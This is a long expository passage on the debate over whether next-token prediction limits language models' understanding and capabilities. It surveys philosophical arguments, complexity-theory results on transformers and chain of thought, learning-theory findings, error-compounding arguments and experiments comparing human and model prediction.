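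The three philosophers answer that engineers adjusted the weights to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is a function of the system, in the sense of what its makers designed it to do. But developers then adjust the same weights again to answer questions and give advice, and by the same reasoning those become functions too. The philosophers compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40, by contrast, is still just a water displacer on this account. Its makers designed it to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, there is little sign that the company ever changed the basic formula for that purpose.

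That argument proves less than it seems to. It gives a base model no function beyond prediction, so a sceptic could limit the objection to base models. Function also doesn't determine capability, since WD-40 lubricates even though it was developed to displace water.

In another argument, about explanation, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one language model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor advice on whisking an egg. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. They compare the slogan that models just predict tokens with the gene's-eye view in biology, the idea that natural selection acts only on genes. Copying genes is essential to evolution, but a description of the copying leaves out how genes work together in a genome and how organisms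 develop. Similarly, "it adds one token at a time" describes how the model assembles a paragraph but leaves out the learned relations among tokens that make the paragraph coherent.

The training data explains why one of the two models has baseball facts and the other doesn't. But if the baseball model correctly answers a question that appears nowhere in its training text, a full explanation also has to cover what the model learned from that text and how it used what it learned.

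### Can the low-level account explain everything?

Cappelen and Dever consider how a sceptic might repair the "just" argument by adding the premise that next-token prediction fully explains everything the model does. If that premise were true, there would be nothing left for understanding or reasoning to explain.

They reply that nobody knows how to establish such a premise, for language models or for brains. They also ask what "everything" includes. If it includes the model's understanding of questions, the sceptic has explained that understanding and can't deny it. If it excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

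The sceptic has a partial answer to both replies. In one sense the new premise is easy to establish, because the weights, the text so far and the random draw together determine every token. Researchers lack only an account of why those particular weights produce the right answer to, say, a geometry problem. The sceptic can also avoid assuming the conclusion by describing the output neutrally, as strings of tokens, and leaving open whether they are answers to anything. The argument is then that a low-level account explains every string, so we have no reason to suppose there is any understanding behind them.

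### Four ways to debunk a mind

That argument is one of four in a classification by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*. All four start from facts about how a model came to be, or how it produces its output, and conclude that its behaviour is no evidence of a mind. Some hold that a mental explanation is superfluous, others that something rules it out:

| Starting point | Mental explanation superfluous | Mental explanation ruled out |
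|---|---|---|
| How the model was trained | It trained on human descriptions of experience, which fully explains why it describes experiences of its own | It learned by predicting words, and only a life among other speakers gives understanding |
| How the model works | Next-token prediction fully explains its apparent assertions, so there is no need to suppose it has beliefs | It multiplies matrices, which involves no body, and pain requires a body |

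An argument that the mind is superfluous has to show that accepting the low-level explanation requires rejecting the mental one, and that the low-level explanation is the better of the two.

It is harder than it looks to show that a mechanical explanation of a system competes with a psychological one. Most people see no conflict in saying that someone reached for a glass because they were thirsty and because certain neurons fired. A sceptic who sees a conflict in the case of language models must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain why only the machine has the problem. Pointing to how a model was trained doesn't settle the matter either, because "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to do something that can at least be described as a logic problem, and knowing that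 it was trained on such problems doesn't show whether it learned to solve them.

There is a serious argument that the two kinds of explanation always compete. If the firing of neurons is enough to move the arm, then the thirst plays no part in causing the movement, unless the movement has two sufficient causes. *Deflating Deflationism* acknowledges this argument in a footnote and notes that many philosophers would rather accept two sufficient causes than deny that wanting something can make a person reach for it. Jerry Fodor thought that if wanting had no such effect, nearly all his beliefs would be false "and it's the end of the world". A sceptic can still accept the argument, but it would also remove human thought from the causes of human behaviour, so it could not be a reason for ranking people above language models.

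Sometimes an explanation of how a model produces its output does compete with a mental explanation. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of pain would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are weak evidence that it feels pain. Similarly, if a test question and its answer are both in the training data, the model may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out. BERT succeeded on a test of argument comprehension by relying on a few words that hinted at the right answers. In each case, the competing explanation is a specific account of how the model arrived at its output, and an experimenter can test it against the mental explanation by changing the question.

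The second condition usually depends on simplicity, since the low-level explanation doesn't posit beliefs or reasoning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between explanations only when other things are equal, and that here they aren't. In the Sally-Anne test, one character moves an object while another is away, and the subject has to say where the absent character will look for it. If a model passes because it can represent what others believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability. The fact that the model multiplies matrices doesn't support this prediction, because it would be equally true if the model failed. Sceptics do predict that small changes to the wording will make the model fail, but they base this on the hypothesis that the model matches surface patterns, which could be true or false of a model that multiplies matrices.

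This criticism applies more to the slogan than to the mathematics. Someone with all the weights could calculate the probability of every token for any text, which is as precise as a prediction can be. But that calculation amounts to running the model, which gives one answer at a time and doesn't show which changes to the wording would matter. To learn that, researchers still need an account of the middle level.

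Arguments in the right-hand column don't need competition, but the sceptic has to show that some condition is necessary for the capacity and that the model fails to meet it. According to *Deflating Deflationism*, critics have seldom shown either. One example is the claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model has no picture of the reader's state of mind. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that training on human ratings might well teach a system something about readers. It doesn't show that this happens, but the possibility means that the critic can't infer from the training alone that the model lacks such a picture.

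### When a low-level description rules something out

A sceptic can still use low-level descriptions. Millière and Buckner accept an argument from "it only does X" if evidence shows that a system so defined inherently lacks the capacity in question. The proof about exclusive-or meets this condition because it shows that no choice of weights lets a defined class of systems perform a specific task, so more training or better data would not help.

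The history of that result also shows how easily people read too much into a proof. According to *The XOR Problem*, another chapter from the same course as *Breaking Through*, the result helped bring on a slump in funding and interest that lasted from roughly 1969 to 1986. Yet the proof covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable units. Adding one more layer is enough to compute exclusive-or, and also parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s in a list is odd. In 1969 the field had no widely known way to train these larger networks.

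Less formal descriptions can also support negative conclusions if they are specific. For instance, a network that always makes a verb agree with the nearest noun will get some verbs wrong. A model whose training data ends in June, and which cannot search the web, can only guess who won a July election. This second limit depends on the whole product, since adding a search tool would remove it without changing the model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) therefore asks critics to specify the tools and software around a model as well as its pretraining objective.

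"It predicts the next token" is too general a description to show that language models can't do something. By the chain rule of probability, any process that produces text, including a novelist writing, has some set of next-token probabilities. So the description doesn't rule out any text a novelist could write. A proof that language models can't do a task would have to start from restrictions on how they compute those probabilities, such as a fixed number of layers or limited numerical precision.

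## Whether writing one token at a time limits what can be computed

Writing one token at a time doesn't by itself rule out any text, even the kind a person would plan from the ending. A mystery writer, for example, often chooses the murderer before writing the first sentence, which a language model has to write first. Imagine mysteries only two words long, a clue followed by a culprit. The author picks the culprit first, choosing the butler or the cook with equal probability. For the butler, the clue is "gloves" 80% of the time and "flour" 20% of the time, and for the cook these are reversed. The story "gloves, butler" therefore comes up 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the time. A program that writes the clue first can match this by writing "gloves" half the time and following it with "butler" 80% of the time. It can match the frequencies of the other three stories in the same way.

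Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that by the chain rule, a next-token predictor can match any distribution over texts. This holds even if the writers planned, deleted and revised, because the distribution covers only the finished texts.

The chain rule guarantees only that the right probabilities exist. The probability of a novel's opening word depends on every story that could follow it, and a network of a given size may be unable to compute that probability. Even if some setting of the weights could compute it, training might not find that setting. And even where training can find it in theory, existing models may not have learned it.

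### What a single run can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all the tokens within each layer in parallel, so a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2024) argues that language models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" and therefore weak representational power.

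Some tasks suit such a machine. Many people can count separate piles of votes at the same time to find out which of two candidates won an election. Following a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps is harder to divide up. One can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

Complexity theorists have made this difference precise. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering in a single run can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. These circuits contain gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input length, up to some fixed power of it, but the longest chain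 of gates from input to output must stay below a fixed limit.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the proof in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The proof builds a small circuit to compute each operation in a layer, then connects the circuits in order. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. The circuit includes majority gates because attention computes averages.

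If standard conjectures are true, TC⁰ contains neither the cup problem nor the problem of deciding whether a traveller can get from one station to another on a network of one-way lines. But nobody has proved those conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that, as far as anyone knows, TC⁰ might contain every problem that computers can solve in a reasonable time.

The result also depends on the precision of the numbers the network computes with. It allows slightly more digits as the input gets longer. If the number of digits is the same for every input length, the limit is tighter and doesn't depend on a conjecture. No transformer of this kind can determine in a single run whether 1s outnumber 0s for lists of every length.

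These theorems all concern inputs of unlimited length. Real models have a maximum input length, perhaps 256,000 tokens, and for any maximum, some network is large enough to do the cup task. If the conjectures hold, the theorems show that no single network can do the task for lists of every length. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail.

### What intermediate steps add

A chatbot seldom has to answer in one run, because it can write a chain of thought first, and each token of that adds another run of the network. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, depending on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length n:

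| Intermediate tokens | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Hardly more, and no known problem where the steps help |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Also the cups, and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | Also the one-way stations |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

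A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Examples include sorting a list, finding the shortest route and solving a system of linear equations. With no limit on the intermediate text, a transformer can compute anything a computer can.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time by fixed rules. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records one step of the machine: the symbol the machine wrote, which way it moved and what state it is in. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current position. It uses attention to add up the recorded moves to get that position, find the last step at which the machine was there,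 and read off what the machine wrote. Suppose the machine starts at position 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now at position 1, where it last was at its second step, so the transformer needs the symbol written at that step.

The construction uses an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, and slightly changes how the network rescales its numbers. Ordinary softmax attention gives every token at least a little weight. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the intermediate text has no length limit. This weakens the objection that the earlier theorem was about a different machine.

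LeCun's point about a constant number of steps therefore holds for each token but not for an answer with intermediate text. A defender of the limit could name a task outside polynomial time, but people have no general method for solving large cases of those either. The amount of computation required is a better objection. A million intermediate tokens is a lot for a thousand-token question, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect that running a large model a polynomial number of times will often be impractical.

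These theorems describe what some setting of the weights can do, but trained models can fall well short of it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then asked for the sum of the numbers for certain words. When they had to answer immediately, even models with hundreds of billions of weights could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words. When they could write intermediate text first, DeepSeek's R1 handled over 100 words and OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176.

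Sinha and colleagues point out that addition can be done in parallel, so the theorem does not explain this result. A single run of a suitable transformer could add far more than six numbers. These models had not learned to do so, and the intermediate text let them succeed with what they had learned.

### Learning from worked steps

Whether training can find the right weights is a separate question. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studies a simple next-token predictor with no attention and no hidden nonlinear functions. It scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens so far and picks the one with the highest score. Malach proves that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which this predictor efficiently learns a close approximation.

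Exclusive-or, which no linear rule can compute in one go, shows how this can work. With one intermediate token, c, two linear rules are enough for inputs a and b:

c = 1 if a + b − 1.5 ≥ 0, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2c − 0.5 ≥ 0, otherwise 0

If both inputs are 1, then c is 1 and the second total is −0.5, so the answer is 0. If only one input is 1, then c is 0 and the second total is 0.5, so the answer is 1. Choosing a token supplies the missing nonlinearity, because the first sum can be −1.5, −0.5 or 0.5, but the text can contain only a 0 or a 1.

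Larger computations work the same way, with one token for each small threshold decision. Learning is easy because the training texts contain the correct value at every step. The learner never has to discover a long computation from its result. It only has to solve many separate linear problems, for which fast methods exist. (The theorem lets the predictor use different weights at each position in the text, which real models don't do.)

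Learning depends heavily on the worked steps in the training texts. Suppose the task is to tell whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of n bits is odd. From inputs and final answers alone, the usual training methods need on the order of 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. If the training texts include intermediate results, the task becomes easy, and the number of extra tokens needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity, and shows that one can sometimes shorten the texts, but training then takes much more computation.

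He also tested small networks. A linear model with 162 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, continued "Alice was tired, so" with "she decided to take a nap". A few words later, though, she started to cry and heard a noise that turned out to be a tree. A network with 775 million weights and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from fully worked examples. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with about 5% for GPT-4.

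Malach concludes that if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, then in theory a simple next-token predictor could learn it from suitable data. This refutes the claim that the training objective makes intelligence impossible in principle. The result is less helpful as a guide to building such a system, because the suitable data would be a record of the program's internal steps, and someone would need the program to produce that record. Web pages contain some worked steps, such as proofs and solved exercises, but people leave out most of their thinking when they write.

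### When next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for the opposite case, an easy task that next-token training doesn't teach. Their task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a centre. Here is a small example with two arms:

7 → 12 → 35 → 80

7 → 51 → 4 → 63

The model sees the links in random order, such as 4 → 63 and 7 → 12, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 63. It has to write the path "7, 51, 4, 63". The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal. Only one link leads into 63, and it comes from 4. Only one leads into 4, and it comes from 51. Continuing back to the start gives the whole path, which the model then only has to write in the forward direction.

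The models didn't learn this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 examples until they fitted the examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. The follow-up study *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) stresses that the failure occurs even with two arms and paths of length five.

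This happens because next-token training gives the network the correct earlier numbers as input. When it is trained to predict the third number in the path, its input includes the correct second number, 51, so it only has to find the link that starts with 51. The same method works for every later number, so the network soon gets these right without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues.

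Only the first number after the start requires planning, and by now it is the only one left to learn from. A network that has learned four of five backward steps correctly still gets this number wrong, so its loss doesn't fall as it gets closer to the solution. With ten candidate rules for each of five steps, it might have to search through 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path.

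Several experiments support this account. When the researchers supplied a wrong first number, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, though it didn't lead to the goal. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, they learned the task, even the small ones trained from scratch. In a third experiment, the researchers hid the correct earlier numbers during training, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Most models then failed to fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new cases. The networks were therefore capable of computing a solution, but the original training method kept them from learning it.

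This is the best evidence in the debate for a limit that comes from next-token prediction itself, but the limit is on learning from answers given without working. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it doesn't contradict Malach's theorem, because the useful working, the reversed path, never appears before the first number. If the training texts had included it there, the first number would have been as easy to find as the others. They suspect ordinary text has the same problem. A novelist may plan a backstory to resolve a conflict, while a model that sees the conflict and backstory first can learn to predict the resolution without learning to plan. They say this conjecture would be hard to test.

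*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to creativity. It tests simplified creative tasks. Some involve finding new connections in an abstract network of facts, as in wordplay or research, and others involve constructing new patterns, as in designing a maths problem. Next-token training was short-sighted and led to too much memorising. Methods that learn to predict several tokens together produced more varied and original output. These results give developers a reason to try other training objectives, but they come from small artificial tasks and don't show that a large next-token predictor can't produce original work.

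### Whether anything could learn human behaviour

A much broader argument would rule out every method of learning from examples. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building a system with human-like cognition from examples is computationally intractable, meaning that no method could do it in a feasible amount of time.

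They define a task called AI-by-Learning, in which a learner can draw any number of examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The learner has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that chooses suitable behaviour. The program need only do slightly better than random choice, and the learner is allowed to fail most of the time.

The proof relies on Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. The task is to determine, given a source of examples, whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, as is generally believed, AI-by-Learning has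 none either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about human behaviour, but the proof needs a learner that can handle any examples, including ones chosen to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. A method could exploit such structure and still be useless on arbitrary data, so it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

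Guerzhoy adds that replacing "human-like cognition" in the proof with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. This seems to refute the proof as it stands.

A better proof would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no learner's built-in preferences suit it. One possible argument, which Guerzhoy considers, is that people can carry out complicated algorithms whose steps are hard to recover from the results. He replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data includes their working. Malach's theorem also assumes that the data includes the working. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning from data can produce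 human-like intelligence, and nobody has proved that it can.

### Compounding errors

Even a model that has learned a task well makes occasional mistakes, and a long answer gives it many chances. LeCun argues on these grounds that language models are "doomed". Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

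P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun says that this problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The numbers are certainly striking:

| Error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At an error rate of 1% per token, about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be correct. The same table shows that if the error rate drops tenfold, answers ten times as long are equally reliable. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains in accuracy on single steps can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

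Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes that the formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

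Whether errors in different tokens are independent matters less than people on both sides suppose. By the chain rule, the probability of a flawless answer is the product, over all tokens, of the probability that each is right given that all the earlier ones were. If that probability is always 99%, a flawless answer of n tokens has probability 0.99^n, whatever happens after a mistake. The chance of success avoids this exponential decline only if the error rate falls as a correct answer gets longer, or if mistakes can be repaired.

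Sinha and colleagues used their adding task, with one new word per turn, to test how the error rate changes. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn soon made mistakes. In one group of models with up to 32 billion weights, even the best made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse a model did at turn 100, perhaps because next-token training had led it to continue in the same style. Errors were therefore not independent, and this dependence made the models do worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

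However, for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model aim to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. They also found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning, which may be enough to explain the result.

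Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that most tokens carry hardly any risk of error. They cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and they propose that serious errors occur mainly at those tokens. That would make long answers more reliable, but less so than they suggest. If 9% of tokens are risky at every length, a 1,000-token answer has 90 of them. With a 1% error rate on those tokens and no errors elsewhere, the whole answer is correct 40% of the time, and this probability still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, the share of risky tokens would have to shrink as answers get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together.

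The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar decay and also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if every token has to match a reference text, but it is wrong for a model that writes "31 + 31 + 28 is 80", then "no, that's 90", and then gives the right answer. A comment in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* makes the related point that text can differ greatly from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

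The calculation changes if a language model can recover from its errors. Miranda proposes treating the model as either on track or off track. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step when on track, and a 10% chance of noticing and recovering when off track. In the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, and that figure doesn't fall any further however long the text gets. Miranda wants to measure whether real systems fit this pattern, and the recovery rate surely varies from task to task.

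Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used methods outside the model to deal with its errors. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests, language models went wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

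Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh run of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They repeated the run until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out responses that looked faulty, for example because the format was wrong. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability:

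pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of four votes reduces the error from one in 100 to about one in 96 million. At that rate, a run of a million moves would be entirely correct about 99% of the time. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using relatively small models with no special training in reasoning.

The models at the centre of this are ordinary next-token predictors, and all the additions are in the software around them, though LeCun might call the result a major redesign. Computers and communication networks depend on the same kind of error correction, since their hardware also occasionally loses or flips a bit.

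Voting works only if somebody first divides the task into small steps and the model gives the right answer at each step more often than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a four-vote lead lowers its accuracy on that step to 16%.

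## What a system must learn in order to predict text well

Malach's theorem shows what a next-token predictor could learn from texts chosen for the purpose. It leaves open whether ordinary text teaches a model more than which words tend to go together. A model can predict many tokens from such patterns alone. For example, grammar makes "of" very likely after "a pair". *BOW* (2025), a study of how to train models to reason about the next word, contrasts this with a passage in which the narrator's mother gives them socks and a swimsuit. The passage later continues "This winter, to stay warm, I put on a pair of". "Jeans" and "gloves" would both be grammatical, but to prefer "socks", a reader has to remember the gift and know what people wear in the cold.

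### Modelling what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the view that good prediction takes much more than word statistics. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that to predict the next token well, a system has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The reasoning is that patterns in text come from facts about the world and about the people who write. Training texts contain too many tokens for a model to store, so it has to compress the patterns, and the best way to do that is to capture what causes them. People's thoughts and feelings affect what they write, so a good enough predictor would learn about those too. In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever called prediction the way to "operationalize understanding", meaning to make a vague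 idea measurable.

An early experiment fits this view on a small scale. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes how Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in reviews. The network came to track whether a review was angry or happy because this helped it predict the characters.

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a more ambitious example, which it credits to the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. One patient, a bat farmer, comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to write down the fever when it happens, but a model has to predict it from the first half of the case history.

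Suppose a fever follows a cough in 30% of all patients but in 90% of bat farmers. A model that knows only the general figure has an average loss of 1.12 when it predicts whether a bat farmer with a cough will get a fever. If it also learns the connection with bats, the loss falls to 0.33, so training pushes it to do so. The model has then learned one more correlation, but not a theory of the disease. AGI Friday predicts that a network trained to keep lowering its loss will eventually build a theory, which could also predict what medicine will help. A theory would also apply to combinations of symptoms that appear in no earlier note.

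Whether training gets that far depends partly on how often doing so improves a prediction. If one token in a million depends on the connection with bats, learning it lowers the average loss by less than 0.000001. A model can therefore have a very low average loss while missing much of what Sutskever describes. His claim is plausible for a nearly perfect predictor, but for a real model, researchers have to test how much of its success comes from simpler patterns.

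Ranard (2026) faced this problem when designing a test in which a model sees the first part of an equation in a technical paper and writes a forecast of the rest. Some of the remaining symbols follow from reasoning about the subject, while others depend on how people typeset equations. Ranard checks whether a separate model gives the hidden text a higher probability after reading the forecast. For comparison, the separate model also reads some of the paper's recent text in place of the forecast.

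### Whether the writer's ability is a ceiling

Patel asked Sutskever whether a system that learns to predict people could do better than people. Sutskever answered that one could ask it what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, a good enough model might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. His answer is a conjecture about how well models extrapolate.

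Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, has a stronger argument, which is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. One line reads:

8633, 89, 97

Suppose a writer multiplies 89 by 97 and puts the product, 8633, before the two factors. A predictor gets 8633 before it gets either factor, so the writer's multiplication problem becomes a factoring problem for the predictor. Suppose also that each number is one token and that the writer uses only two-digit primes, of which there are 21. A predictor that ignores the product and treats these primes as equally likely gives 89 a probability of 1/21, for a loss of 3.04 nats. A predictor that can factor 8633, and has learned that the smaller factor comes first, can get its loss close to zero. Predicting 97 is then much easier, because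 it only requires dividing 8633 by 89.

The writer's computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but factoring the product is so hard that widely used encryption depends on it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to factor such products, but the example shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement well beyond the writer's own ability. He makes the same point about scientific papers and news stories, whose writers learned the outcome from the world and only had to report it. The point also applies to mistakes, which are easy to make, but an observer has to know someone well to predict exactly which ones they will make.

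Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models are training on a task harder than being a human. That is true of doing the task perfectly, which no model does. A commenter on the post compared this to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player receives the opponent's move in advance, in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the games may be guessing. Similarly, the predictor with a loss of 3.04 has learned which numbers are prime but nothing about factoring.

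Another commenter objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human, whereas a chess program aims to win. Someone replied that if the records name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could be asked to continue a game that White wins. This works only if the model can judge which moves lead to a win better than the players could. Training it to predict the next token rewards that ability but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

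### People against small models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do at the training task itself. Sixty people guessed passages from web pages one token at a time, much as Shannon's subject had guessed letters, and were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, then a leading model, got 56% on the same texts. GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model with 125 million weights, also scored higher than every player. Practice hardly helped the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. Their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

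Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to text cut into pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap became considerably smaller. Because training scores the whole set of probabilities and not only the top guess, they also ran a second experiment, in which 54 people saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. The estimated human score was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. This result is less certain, because some players found the scoring confusing and people are bad at giving accurate probabilities.

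People wrote much more coherent text than these models did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all of them. Prediction also rewards very broad knowledge, such as how often rare names occur. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model could beat people at prediction by storing more facts and still plan poorly.

The experiment therefore weakens arguments on both sides. Next-token prediction is hard, even for people. But GPT-Neo-125M, which has nothing like human intelligence, did it better than they did, so predicting text better than people isn't enough to show that a system understands what they understand.

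### The evolution analogy

Hussain and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution, calling humans "just next-child producers". Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, and it produced animals that do mathematics. Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post that someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even as a distant goal. A monk's brain also evolved to promote reproduction, yet he can take a vow of celibacy.

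One example is enough to refute the general principle that simple objectives produce only simple systems, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, because evolution differs from pretraining in several ways. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured general abilities. Animals also use their bodies to act on the world and learn from the results, which a model never does in pretraining. Hussain and colleagues reply that people wrote the text with purposes in mind, and a model could predict it better by learning to represent those purposes. The model might then acquire something like human goals from the text, without having lived a human life.

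Evolution and training also search in different ways. A genome is too small to hold everything an animal needs to know, such as its mother's face, so selection favoured animals that could learn during their lives. Training adjusts a model's billions of weights directly to fit the text, and those weights can store a great many facts and phrases, which may reduce the pressure to develop general methods. But evolution depends on useful mutations occurring, while backpropagation calculates which way to change every weight. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

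Alexander admits that the simple analogy is "slightly off". He compares evolution to the companies that design AI systems, and next-token prediction to learning within a lifetime, which some neuroscientists think also works by prediction. That version fits better, but it depends on a theory of the brain, whereas the simple analogy depends only on evolution having produced human minds, which hardly anyone doubts.

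Both versions support the claim that training on prediction could produce intelligence, but not that it must. Selection for reproduction also produced mushrooms and oak trees, which reproduce successfully without doing mathematics. To show that prediction must produce intelligence, one would have to rule out every way of predicting equally well without it. This is nearly possible for the list of primes, because a model that reliably predicts the factors of products it has never seen must be factoring them in some way. Nobody has a comparable argument for ordinary text, where a model can improve its predictions in many ways at once.

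### Embers of autoregression

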